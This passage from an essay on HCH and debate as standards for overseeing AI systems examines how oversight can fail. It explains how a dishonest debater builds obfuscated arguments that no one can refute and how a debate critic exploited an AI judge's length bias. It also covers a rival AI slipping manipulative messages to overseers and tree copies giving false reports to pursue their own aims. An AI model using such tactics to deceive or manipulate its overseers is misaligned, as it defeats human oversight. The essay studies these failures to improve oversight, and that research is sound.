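3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003.

Voting raises the chance that all 1,000 steps are right to about 0.997, for three times the work. Ought recognised that a growing tree has to "amplify reliability along with capability", and voting seems to do this for modest extra work.

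But copies of one person aren't independent. They learned the same physics from the same teachers and have the same blind spots. Suppose all the copies share a tenth of Hugh's mistakes, so that they all get one step in 10,000 wrong. With three votes per step, the chance of getting all 1,000 steps right is then about 0.90, and even a million votes per step couldn't raise it above 0.905. If the copies share half their mistakes, the chance is about 0.61.

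As in the million-step puzzle, voting catches occasional slips. If one copy of Hugh misreads a number, another will probably read it correctly. But if Hugh has a false belief about how magnets fail, every copy has it. Asking the same question in several ways may expose some shared mistakes. Bringing in other people would probably expose more, but their values would then influence the standard too.

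### An argument whose author can't find the flaw

Someone can also deliberately build an obfuscated argument, which has one false step among so many true ones that nobody, including its author, can say which step is false. Beth Barnes and Christiano ran into such arguments while testing debate with human debaters and judges. One debater defended the right answer to a physics problem and the other a wrong one. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they couldn't simply work out the answer.

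*Debate update* explains that Barnes and Christiano had already changed the rules several times to stop simpler tricks, but none of these changes stopped obfuscated arguments. Dishonest debaters were evasive, so Barnes and Christiano introduced a fixed format of claims and objections. Dishonest debaters also used ambiguous words and settled on a meaning later, so another rule let opponents question a copy of the debater from when the statement was made. Human debaters can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

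Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number. An honest debater says it has smaller prime factors and relies on a test that can show this without finding them. A dishonest debater says it has none, picks some number X, and claims both that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above X. At least one of these claims must be false. To identify a false claim, the honest debater would have to know roughly where the factors are, and if they could reliably tell which side of X a factor was on, they could factor the number.

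Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular argument would cause trouble in practice, because it looks so different from an honest one. But a similar construction works for any false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims

1. A
2. A implies F.

Since F is false, exactly one of these claims is false. It's the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The debater can then split each claim in two. To defend A, they pick another uncertain statement B and claim that B implies A, and that "B implies A" implies A. Doing the same for the second claim gives four claims, of which exactly one is false. Ten rounds give 1,024 claims and twenty give 1,048,576, but still only one is false. The debater doesn't know which, because they don't know whether A, B and the rest are true.

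In the physics debates, people did this in ordinary language. They chose a subclaim that sounded like something an honest debater would say, and that would probably be true if their answer was right but had about a 50% chance of being true otherwise. After repeating this many times, they were either defending something true or had collected enough false assumptions to support a false answer. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they studied.

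Honest arguments weren't obviously different. Two of them already had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a final step, a requirement that Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. An honest expert who knows the answer from long experience with similar problems may still need a very long argument to convince someone without that experience. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same difficulty for AI systems, where a computation that is short for the system can be too long for it to write out in steps that a person can judge.

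The ideal tree is less vulnerable than a debate because it can check every claim. A node that receives the argument with 1,048,576 claims can have a copy examine each one. If the copies never make mistakes, one of them finds the false claim. But if each copy wrongly rejects one true claim in a thousand, the node gets about 1,049 false alarms along with the real one, and an honest argument of the same length produces about as many. Three independent votes on each claim would cut the false alarms to about three, and five would remove almost all of them, but no number of votes would remove mistakes that the copies share.

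No system that people could build can assign a copy to every claim in a sufficiently long argument. Barnes and Christiano therefore believe the problem may be an important limit on iterated amplification as well as debate. In iterated amplification, it arises when somebody splits a question into subquestions that the model can't answer. Telling such a split from a good one sometimes requires working through the entire tree. They concluded that we may only be able to trust arguments that are small enough to check, or that would be wrong only if they contained many flaws. They also believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind.

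### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds by making the honest debater's job easier. One AI system, Alice, gives an answer and splits the question into subclaims. Another, Bob, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, without having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice is rewarded for correctly predicting Bob's errors, and the reward is larger when the errors are larger.

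Suppose Alice makes 100 subclaims, and she and Bob both know that exactly one is false, but neither knows which. Bob can give each subclaim a 99% chance of being true and still say that the main claim is false. Alice can't exploit the flaw because she doesn't know where it is either. Whichever subclaim she picks is almost certainly true, so Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point and she gains almost nothing.

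If Alice is honest, Bob can't keep doubting her without eventually contradicting himself or the human judge. The rewards increase each round, so what she gains at that point outweighs anything she has lost. But this guarantee depends on two assumptions. Alice must know the correct answer to every subclaim she might have to defend, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. More precisely, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the answer to each subclaim changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most

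ρ × ε.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. To overturn the conclusion that most studies favour the drug, a critic has to discredit a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If the critic picks that quarter at random, each favourable study has a 1 in 4 chance of being discredited, but the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. In a proof that needs all of its 1,000 steps, a critic has to discredit only one. Each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being chosen, so ρ is 1,000.

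An honest Alice whose only practical arguments are unstable will lose, even though she's right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety, since a dishonest Alice can't win by making her argument unstable. An overseer would therefore reject some good accelerator designs. A design's safety may depend on the shielding, the magnets and the shutdown system all working, and unless there are backups, the argument that it is safe fails if the claim about any one of them is false.

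The protocol has other limits. Bob catches a dishonest Alice only on average over many questions, not necessarily on each one. The work the proof allows him grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so Alice can make only a few at a time. The July 2026 version corrects the definition of stability, after three of the authors found a mistake in the original main theorem.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average guarantee with one that holds for every individual question. In its protocol, Bob can win immediately by showing that Alice's conclusion is too sensitive to errors in her subclaims. Otherwise he picks a subclaim to pursue. Suppose Alice says that a majority of papers support her and counts two-thirds of them in her favour. If her conclusion is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counted don't support her, so Bob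 can pick one of the counted papers at random and have at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching her. If she counts only 50 out of 99, a single false one could change the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

Over five levels with ρ = 4, Bob's chance of catching Alice in a single debate is at least 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. He may need thousands of debates to be confident, but that is far fewer than the roughly 9.5 billion claims at the bottom of a full tree with 99 subclaims per node. For a long proof, debate may take as much work as checking every step. If Alice splits a proof of 1,024 steps in half ten times, ρ is only 2 at each level, but the bound is still 1 in 2¹⁰, and 2¹⁰ equals the number of steps. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgments as a black box, meaning that it can request judgments but can't use any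 information about how people reach them.

Both protocols assume that the human's judgment at the last step is correct. One commenter on the 2025 result imagined a judge who always finds positive claims more probable than negative ones. Mathematical guarantees about the debaters don't remove the judge's bias, which Alice could exploit because she writes the subclaims and chooses which to pursue.

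### What can a node safely read?

A long and skilful message could do worse than exploit a bias. It could frighten Hugh, convince him of something false, or persuade him to ignore his instructions. Christiano thinks people who receive arbitrary complex inputs are likely to behave badly, so he would restrict each node to a set of inputs small enough for Hugh to behave reasonably on all of them.

A high-bandwidth overseer is a node that can read large inputs, such as a chapter or a whole conversation, while a low-bandwidth overseer sees only very small pieces. If a message is two words from a vocabulary of 1,000, there are a million possible messages, and a research team could conceivably check how Hugh responds to each one. With ten words there are 10³⁰ possible messages, which is too many to check.

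Christiano concedes that under this restriction Hugh, like the editor who can read only two pages, loses whatever knowledge he can use only on large inputs. Wei Dai applies this point to the knowledge that is supposed to keep the system safe. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, he uses translation as an analogy for corrigibility, which roughly means helping users and keeping them in control. A translator may recognise that a sentence is insulting without being able to say which word makes it so. Similarly, Hugh might notice that an AI system is steering a user towards a decision, but only by reading the whole conversation, which no copy can do if each sees just two words.

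The tree could try to recover this knowledge by learning from people outside it, but Wei Dai thought this would run into the same problem. Showing those people large pieces of material may corrupt their judgment, which the tree would then learn from, while showing them small pieces won't give the tree the information it needs. He also asked what the restricted copies contribute if they can only do literal-minded tasks that don't need independent judgment, since machine learning could do those tasks directly. This objection is especially serious for HCH as a standard, because the reason to copy Hugh was to use his judgment, and the restriction that protects it also leaves him little chance to use it.

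Limiting the length of messages may not even keep harmful ideas out. One defender of the tree argued that it's much harder to convert someone to a worldview in 280 characters than in a book. A critic replied that the first 280 characters only have to get Hugh to ask a question whose answer will move him a little closer to that worldview.

Another suggestion is that nodes should refuse to answer questions on dangerous topics, such as politics. Wei Dai objected that moral and social progress inevitably involves politics, so the tree couldn't help with it. Such a tree also couldn't define the right decision about an accelerator if that decision depended on how to share the risks among people.

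The same defender assumed that nobody outside the tree would be trying to attack it. Copies of Hugh wouldn't normally search through millions of messages for one that manipulates people, so harmful inputs might be rare. Wei Dai pointed out that a rival AI system could do that search and send in an innocent-looking message. When HCH judges an AI system, keeping outsiders away can't prevent this risk, because the tree has to read the accelerator design and the explanation, and the system under review produced both.

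### Ideas that spread because they persuade

A harmful idea can start with one of the copies and spread from there. Wentworth imagines a copy far down the tree who ignores the question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the reply is persuasive, the next copy up passes it on, even if it's wrong.

Suppose that one in a million of the billion copies at the bottom of a ten-level tree sends such a message, making 1,000 in total. When several reach the same node, the copy there chooses which to pass on, and the most convincing ones continue upwards. The message that reaches the top may then be the result of a huge search for persuasive arguments, even though nobody set up that search and every copy may have passed on what it thought was most important.

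Wentworth adds that people tend to leave out evidence against their own answers without meaning harm. Leaving it out makes the answers more convincing, which helps them spread.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a simple case of persuasion beating accuracy with an AI judge. In early trials, a critic with no length limit soon dominated the debate by exploiting the judge's bias towards long answers. The paper warns that judges may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when questions have no objective answer, as with value judgments.

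The ideas most likely to spread through a tree of people may look ordinary. One researcher compares them to attractors, which are states that a system returns to after a small disturbance. A familiar human habit, such as treating every question as an emergency, can survive rewording because each reader restores it. A strange pattern that makes readers copy it would spread poorly, because a small copying error could break it. This suggests that screening messages for bizarre content won't be enough.

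Reflection, which lets nodes inspect the tree itself, could help. Copies could search for the same warning in answers to unrelated questions and trace it back to the node that first wrote it. If 1,000 copies give the same warning but all got it from one source, it should count as one piece of evidence. But a reworded warning is harder to trace, and the inspectors are also copies of Hugh, so an argument that tends to persuade Hugh may also persuade them that there is nothing to report.

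Experiments would provide a check that doesn't depend on what Hugh finds convincing. One commenter suggested putting the humans in a science laboratory, where they could test their answers to many subquestions. If one copy says that a magnet will crack at a certain temperature, another can cool a magnet to that temperature and see. Wentworth expected people to avoid tests that they thought would prove them wrong. Experiments also can't show whether a risk is worth taking.

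Christiano's universality condition covers this danger in principle. He expects that ideas competing within a large group could produce systems with something like beliefs, and he wants a universal tree to be better informed than those systems too. If an idea spreads because it exploits a weakness in Hugh's reasoning, the copies in the tree should collectively know about the weakness. The condition describes what a solution would achieve, but not how the copies would achieve it.

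### When Hugh has something better to do than answer

So far, every copy has been trying to answer its question. But HCH is supposed to respond as Hugh would, and Hugh cares about more than answering questions. In an extreme example from a critic of HCH, Hugh knows that the message "42" will save the world and any other message will doom it, so a faithful tree would reply "42" even when asked for the capital of France.

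Hugh might also give a false answer that looks real, unlike the altruist who obviously sends back a cure for cancer instead of an answer. Suppose a copy checking the accelerator's shielding believes the money should go to hospitals. He could report a leak that doesn't exist. The copy above him shares his values but hasn't seen the shielding, so he believes the report. The tree then rejects a design that Hugh might have approved if he had known the truth.

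Choosing an honest person as Hugh makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The tree has resources that the real Hugh has never had, and people with the same values can pursue different goals when they have more power. The critic compares Hugh to someone who wouldn't do something today but might do it with a trillion dollars. Ought's rule that copies should return whatever is most helpful to the person who asked doesn't guarantee truthful answers either, because Hugh may think something other than the truth would be more helpful.

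A defender replied that the tree doesn't need to pursue the best possible outcome. People could use it as a meek research assistant, one that answers even badly chosen questions, to help them design a better system. The critic had no objection to a meek assistant, but saw no argument that HCH would be one. The usual reason to trust the tree is that it does what the human would do, so we need another reason if we want it to answer a question when the human wouldn't. Rejecting irrelevant replies wouldn't change what Hugh wants, and he might look for a way to hide "42" in a permitted reply.

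I think this is a problem with HCH as a standard, though the extreme cases make it look more common than it probably is. Most people asked to check some shielding would just check it. The danger is greatest when an answer will have large consequences, which is also when an overseer most needs to know whether the answer is true.

### Does good intent carry over to the whole?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, has a more basic objection. Even if every copy is good and tries to answer honestly, he sees no reason to expect the whole tree to be good. He compares the tree to John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols. Unlike Searle, Yudkowsky thinks the whole system can understand Chinese even though the person doesn't, but that the person then can't use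 the system to order the food they like.

Similarly, Hugh's good intentions can guide only what he understands. If the tree as a whole understands something that no single copy does, no copy can tell whether the tree is using that understanding well. Letting copies break the rules when something seems wrong wouldn't help, because they wouldn't know when to break them. Yudkowsky called such a tree a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

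His test case is Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that is hard to understand without calculus. He asked how copies who start with arithmetic and can learn algebra in a day would invent it. The only way he could see was for them to carry out the steps of an AI program they didn't understand. That program might have goals of its own, which the copies' kindness would not affect.

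Christiano agreed that well-meaning copies could carry out a harmful process, and he did not argue that a system is safe because its parts are. He thought systems become misaligned because something in them searches for results in a way that causes trouble. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no such searching, combine them in ways that make them more capable without introducing it, and repeat. He thought the disagreement was mainly about whether cognitive work can be split up, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

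This reply makes the problem clearer, but it depends on being able to recognise harmful searching. Yudkowsky illustrates why this is hard with a program for solving a Rubik's Cube. It's much easier to test whether the program solves cubes than to establish that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. A copy who receives the program could run it on a thousand cubes and correctly report that it solved every one, without learning whether it also did something else.

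Christiano hopes that a smarter overseer with some insight into how the program's designer reasons could detect the hidden purpose. In HCH, the overseer is a tree of copies, so whether it could do this again depends on universality. In a universal tree, the copy at the top could ask about side effects and learn of the signals, even though no single copy understands everything. Without universality, the copies' good intentions are little protection. Christiano considered universality plausible for an ideal tree with suitable restrictions and safeguards, but nobody has shown that it holds.

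Yudkowsky objected to copies who live for a day and never learn enough to understand what they are helping to do. He was less worried about a civilisation of long-lived Christianos, which he thought could do nice things. In a later discussion, Hubinger argued that the ideal tree probably wouldn't be dangerous but likely wouldn't be capable enough. Yudkowsky was mainly concerned there that real systems would contain imperfect imitations of people, which could become deadly when they did vast amounts of work. This second objection applies to building an approximation of HCH, whose copies are perfect by definition, while the objection about short-lived copies applies to HCH itself.

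## Would the tree endorse what one person would endorse after long reflection?

Even a tree that made no mistakes could reach a different verdict from one person who had thought about the question for years. In 2021, a commenter asked Shah where people got the idea that HCH offers the same benefits as a human thinking for a long time. Shah and Ajeya Cotra had both made the comparison, but the commenter saw no reason to expect anything similar.

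Christiano replied that the comparison was what he had in mind "if all goes well", and that nobody knew whether it would. Another reply described HCH as one way to define "a human thinking for a long time", and added that the phrase assumes the human's values stay good throughout. Neither the tree nor a real human who somehow lived for 10,000 years would automatically keep good values.

Shah wasn't sure where he had picked up the comparison, but guessed that it came from long comment threads. Adam Shimi traced the idea to Christiano's first posts on the subject. The commenter found Shah's point that the safety argument needs only expert-level ability clearer than the comparison, because the comparison suggests that the tree is built like a single mind.

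Expert-level ability isn't enough to make the tree a standard of endorsement, however. If the tree and the reflective judge disagree about whether to build the accelerator, at most one of them gives the verdict the overseer was looking for.

### An hour and a hundred years

Rafael Harth compares a node at the top of a tree, which has an hour to think, with a single person who thinks for a hundred years. Both split the question into smaller ones and can choose each new question based on the earlier answers. But only the person can go back and forth between asking and answering millions of times.

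This matters because understanding a problem leads to better questions. Someone trying to predict whether China or the United States will lead in general-purpose AI may realise only after some thought that they should ask how much of each country's AI effort goes towards it. Harth models this by supposing that each answer increases a person's understanding by a fixed fraction c of what they already understand. After t questions, their understanding has grown by a factor of

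(1 + c)ᵗ.

Suppose c is 10% for the node, which has time for ten questions, so its understanding grows by a factor of about 2.6. The person working alone has only a few seconds for each question, so assume they gain a thousandth as much from each. They then need about 9,500 questions to catch up, which takes four weeks of full-time work at one question a minute. After that, they can continue for the rest of the century, long after the node has finished. Harth offers this only as an approximation, since real progress comes in jumps.

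The node could ask a copy which question to ask next. Harth doubts that this helps much, because finding the perfect questions should be about as hard as solving the problem. He began his series of posts on factored cognition with questions that turned out to be bad, and he found this out only by trying to answer them.

Nodes can also communicate only through text. A group of copies might work for 1,000 hours, but the node that consulted them reads only their answer. If they discovered along the way that some other question mattered more, they may not have realised it was worth mentioning. Harth believes that one of the main ideas in his series started as a footnote.

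The time limit may be less of an obstacle than Harth suggests. Nodes can pass their notes to fresh copies, and a long enough chain of copies can alternate between asking and answering as often as the person does. The main difficulty is then that each copy has to put a half-formed understanding into words that the next can absorb in a few minutes.

Harth was 85% confident that Ought would not get people who were new to a subject and had 30 minutes each to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook. Before he wrote the series, he would have said between 50% and 60%. But textbook exercises have correct answers, so even a success wouldn't show whether a tree and a person would agree about what is worth doing.

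### A judge who changes and a node who starts afresh

A hundred years of thought would change a person's values as well as their knowledge. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist who learns this has to decide whether a properly informed version of themselves would have read it. They might call the novel brainwashing before reading it, but afterward they would say that it had shown them a better way to live.

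A judge with unlimited time would probably read the novel at some point, become an egoist, and make every later judgment as one. In the tree, one copy of Hugh reads part of the novel, writes a report, and then ends. A persuasive report could still influence the copies above him, but the next copy to receive a question starts as the same altruist as before.

Starting afresh can also get in the way of moral growth. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a man is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. He knows he could save several lives by giving the money to a malaria charity, but he would choose the charity only if he vividly imagined what saving those lives means. A long-lived judge could spend a year working in a malaria clinic. The tree could have a copy watch a film about one for 15 minutes, and he might report that it moved him deeply. The copy who makes the decision then knows that the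 film would move him, but he hasn't been moved. He could treat the report as evidence about what matters, or just as a sign that a copy got upset.

The philosopher David Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that we can't define what is good for someone as what they would want if fully informed. According to a LessWrong post by crazy88 and a co-author, Sobel holds that some lives can be evaluated only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one can make it impossible to experience another without bias. He therefore imagines a person who lives through each possible life in turn, forgets it before the next, and recovers all the memories at the end.

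Sobel objects that remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like living it, and that the whole process might drive the person insane. A tree of copies resembles his amnesia model, except that the memories never come back. No copy has to remember a thousand lives, so the tree avoids the risk of insanity. But the copy who compares the lives has only written descriptions of them, which are even further from the experience than memories are. Each copy also has only 15 minutes, so it can't live through much.

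The equation for considered judgment, J = R[J], hides this issue because R depends on the person. If we write R with a label for the person, Hugh's considered judgment satisfies

J = R₀[J],

where R₀ describes how Hugh answers questions as he is now. Suppose ten years of experience would change how he answers them, so that R₁ describes him afterwards. His later considered judgment satisfies a different equation, and the two can have different solutions. "Further reflection changes nothing" is true of the first solution only while Hugh stays the same.

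The copies of Hugh in the tree can still ask what he would think after ten years. Suppose he is prejudiced against a group of people, and his copies find good evidence that people like him usually lose this prejudice when they live among that group. The copies can then accurately predict the later Hugh's view, but the present Hugh decides whether to adopt it. He may adopt it if he wants to be fair-minded, but he will reject it if he thinks that living among those people would corrupt him.

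According to the philosopher Connie Rosati, full-information accounts identify a person with their current motivations, which leaves no proper place for ideals that conflict with those motivations. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, responds by treating such ideals as part of the person's motivations. This would help a Hugh who already wants to be less prejudiced, but not one who lacks that ideal and would have acquired it by living differently.

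### When the parts pass and the whole fails

The tree can also disagree with a single judge because of how it combines answers. Having several copies vote on each subquestion helps catch mistakes, but it can produce odd results even when no copy has made a mistake. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives an example in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant breached it (q).

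| | Valid contract (p) | Breach (q) | Liable (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but by majority vote the court accepts p, accepts q, and rejects "p and q". The defendant is therefore liable if the court votes on the two premises and then applies the law, but not if it votes directly on liability. This is known as the discursive dilemma.

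Majority votes on separate conditions can even support a decision that every voter rejects. In another example, three employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that it's worth doing only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and they can bear the loss of pay. Each employee doubts a different condition, so all three pass by two votes to one, yet every employee is against giving up the pay rise.

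A tree that votes on subquestions and combines the answers could approve the sacrifice. Exact copies of one person would vote the same way if they all read the same thing, but in practice they might read different documents. Suppose the accelerator has to pass three tests, and each copy of Hugh says yes to each test with probability ⅔, independently, depending on what he happens to read. If hundreds of copies vote on each test, a majority will almost certainly say yes to all three. A single copy who considered all three tests would say yes to every one only about 30% of the time (8 in 27). The tree would then approve a design that most of its members would reject.

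The tree may be right here. If the design passes all three tests and each copy has a ⅔ chance of seeing this, voting corrects the copies' individual mistakes and the tree does better than any single copy. That defence works for questions such as whether the shielding will hold. It is harder to apply to whether a cost is bearable, because there may be no fact for the majority to discover beyond what Hugh would think after considering everything.

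List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They consider procedures that work whatever rational views the members hold, treat all members equally, and treat all propositions equally, so that two propositions with the same pattern of votes get the same result. No such procedure can guarantee that the group's judgments settle every question, contain no contradictions, and include whatever follows logically from them.

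HCH avoids the contradiction by giving the subquestions priority: the copies settle them first, and the answer to the main question follows. But List and Pettit note that nothing independent determines which propositions should come first. One person may accept p and q and conclude that the defendant is liable, while another may be so sure that the defendant isn't liable that they reject p. A single judge can reason in either direction. The copy at the top can too, if he finds the conclusion hard to believe and asks again about the premises, but the copies answering those questions don't know what depends on their answers.

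The group can also avoid contradicting itself by requiring larger majorities. For k propositions, counting each proposition and its negation as one, the group is never inconsistent if it accepts only what more than (k − 1)/k of its members support. In the contract case, k is 3, so the threshold is two-thirds. With 100 connected propositions, the threshold is 99%, and the group would probably leave most of them undecided.

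### Passing up probabilities and reasons

These results concern yes-or-no judgments, and List and Pettit deliberately leave degrees of confidence aside. A tree could therefore do better if its nodes reported probabilities. Suppose a claim is true only if five independent subclaims are all true, and each has a probability of 0.8. Under a weakest-link rule like the one that Ought applied to film reviews, with a threshold of 50%, the argument passes easily because no step looks weak. But the probability that all five subclaims are true is

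0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33,

so the claim is false about two times in three. A node that received the five probabilities could multiply them and reject the claim. For the conclusion to be more likely than not, each subclaim would need a probability of at least 0.87.

Multiplying works only if the subclaims are independent, and the same five reports can support either verdict depending on how the subclaims are related. If all five depend on the same computer simulation, they might always be true or false together, in which case the probability that all are true is 0.8. If each subclaim instead fails in a different fifth of the possible cases, that probability is zero. If three of them are always true or false together and the other two are independent, it is 0.8³, or about 0.51.

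To tell these cases apart, the node needs the reasons behind the numbers. If three copies mention the same simulation, the node can count it once and ask another copy to check it. Reasons also show whether 0.8 reflects long experience or a guess. But they take time to read, and a copy who reads everything relevant is judging the whole case rather than a small part of it. He has 15 minutes to do this, while the single judge could take years.

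### Values that may not come apart

Probability theory gives rules for combining beliefs once we know how they are related, but there may be no such rules for combining values. In 1903, the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts, and he called such wholes organic unities. His example was a person's awareness of a beautiful object, which he thought had great value even though the object with no one to see it and awareness by itself may each have little.

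Suppose two copies of Hugh report the values of A and B. The value of having both is

v(A and B) = v(A) + v(B) + i(A, B),

where i is whatever the combination adds or takes away. Neither copy was asked about i, so someone else has to think of it. Among 30 features of a decision there are 435 pairs, and larger combinations may matter as well.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy makes a related claim about reasons, which he calls holism. A fact that counts in favour of something in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against it. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. Dancy thinks moral reasons work the same way. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, though perhaps not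 if they stole it from a library.

A node whose question concerns only the accelerator's risk to local residents would have this problem. The risk may count for much less if the residents understood it and agreed to it, and for more if they had already refused. The node could answer conditionally, for example "This is a serious objection unless the residents agreed." But 30 yes-or-no features have more than a billion combinations. An imaginary tree can have a copy for each combination, but each copy would have to consider all 30 features at once, so the tree wouldn't have made the judgment any smaller.

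Most features probably don't interact this much. In Cotra's house-hunting example, one copy combines the reports on a neighbourhood into an overall judgment, which works if a short summary contains whatever makes the neighbourhood attractive. The tree and the single judge are more likely to disagree when the verdict depends on many details that nobody could have recognised as important beforehand.

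Reflective equilibrium, a method that the philosopher John Rawls made famous, is harder to reproduce. A person compares their judgments about particular cases with their general principles and revises either until they fit together. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who believes that it would be wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it's fine to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two. This person has to revise at least one of the three beliefs, but none is the obvious starting point for the others.

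If three copies each received one of these beliefs to evaluate, all three might approve. A node that saw their answers could notice the conflict and ask which belief to give up. Giving one up might require changing other beliefs about duties to strangers, which could make the first choice look wrong. The tree can repeat this for several rounds, giving each copy the current list of beliefs, as long as the list is short enough to read.

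The equation J = R[J] describes something close to reflective equilibrium, because at a solution no answer changes when the person consults all the others. The rule that each subquestion must be smaller than the last gives the tree a single answer, but it also means that each answer can depend only on answers to smaller questions. A conclusion therefore can't count as a reason to revise its premises unless some node explicitly asks whether it should. The single judge can revise in both directions, but may settle on different equilibria depending on which belief they examine first.

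### Which verdict has authority?

If the tree approves the accelerator and the reflective judge rejects it, the overseer needs a reason to follow one rather than the other. Philosophers have long discussed a similar question about a person's own good. Henry Sidgwick suggested in 1874 that a person's good might be what they would desire if they could foresee all the consequences of their options. Such a theory explains why it would be bad for someone to drink bleach that they think is water.

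A fully informed person has different needs, however. As crazy88 and the co-author point out, someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a version of them who knows everything would have no wish to. Ideal-adviser theories therefore ask what the informed version would advise. Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a review of essays by the philosopher Peter Railton, quotes his version. Railton imagines giving a person, A, full information and unlimited powers of thought and imagination, which turns A into A+. On his view, what is good for A depends on what A+ would want A to want. Michael Smith similarly proposed that we have reason to do what our fully rational selves would want us to do in our actual situation.

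The single reflective judge is close to A+, so Rosati's objections to such advisers are relevant. Norlin (1995) sets out two of them in a review. One is that a person's good must connect with what the person cares about. Someone who bluntly points out their friends' faults may lack empathy, but an adviser would need empathy to fully understand the friends' discomfort. The blunt person might then have no more reason to follow the adviser than someone who hates chocolate has to order a dessert recommended by a chocolate lover.

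Rosati's other objection is that no coherent adviser could make some of the comparisons. She argues that appreciating a life of sympathetic attention to others takes one kind of personality, and appreciating a life of determined insensitivity takes another. Anyone who could fully appreciate both would be so changeable that they'd have no personality left on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati hasn't shown such an adviser to be impossible, only that imagining one leads to difficult problems. He adds that her arguments apply to advisers who know everything, and that she might accept a theory based on everything the actual person is capable of knowing.

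HCH is closer to that more modest theory. The copy at the top has Hugh's ordinary abilities and cares about what Hugh cares about, so his verdict isn't foreign to Hugh in the way A+'s might be. This also means that if Hugh lacks empathy, every copy lacks it. The wider debate remains unsettled. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that Railton's theory can hardly achieve all its goals.

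Sobel raised another problem, which crazy88 and the co-author call "too many voices". A person's point of view changes over time, so there is a series of informed advisers, one for each moment, and they may disagree. Picking one seems arbitrary, and combining them requires a way to weigh their views. Sobel also worried that an adviser used to near-perfection might think the ordinary person's life so limited that the person would be better off dead. HCH avoids this second worry because none of its copies has known anything better than Hugh's own life. It also replaces the series of advisers with one starting point, though someone still has to choose which day's Hugh to use.

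Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, from 2004, applies the same idea to all of humanity. The AI would follow "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and were more like the people we wish we were. It would act on these extrapolated wishes where they converge and fit together, which is a partial answer to disagreement.

crazy88 and the co-author argue that the objections do less damage to this proposal than to ideal-adviser theories. A theory of what "good" means has to give a plausible answer in every case, whereas a technique that helps an AI find out what is good only has to be accurate enough. They suggest simulating versions of a person from different times and with different histories, and letting them vote and make trades in a kind of parliament. This would deal with the many voices and make the amnesia unnecessary. But if most possible lives drove the person mad, a parliament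 chosen at random would be governed by the mad.

HCH is meant to define the right answer, so its failures can't be excused on the grounds that it is accurate enough. But it is more definite than most advisers. One commenter on the crazy88 post compares the problem to writing a chess program. Defining a good move as one that leads to a win, and specifying how to check for a win, gives the programmer something to approximate, even though no computer can search every game. It would be no use to define a good move as a wise and well-informed one.

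Carlsmith doubts that any of these idealised selves has authority simply because of how it came about. He imagines a version of himself that has a brain the size of a galaxy and wants to fill the world with intricate machines that bounce light around. It can't explain why the machines are so valuable, but says it would be a terrible mistake to create a field of happy puppies instead. It has far more information than Carlsmith does, but it's not obvious that he should obey it.

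One possible test is whether an idealised self would approve of the process that produced it. Carlsmith objects that this is too easy to pass. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might think the brainwashing had helped them see what matters. Similarly, the long-lived judge may approve of every change the years have brought, and the unchanged Hughs in a tree may approve of having avoided those changes.

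Just making the process more thorough doesn't help. If ten copies think about each step for a thousand years, someone can ask why there aren't a hundred copies thinking for a million years, with others to check them. Carlsmith compares this to a game in which people try to name the largest number. Any choice of numbers in HCH is open to the same challenge. The hope is that the verdict stops changing beyond some point, but nobody knows whether it would.

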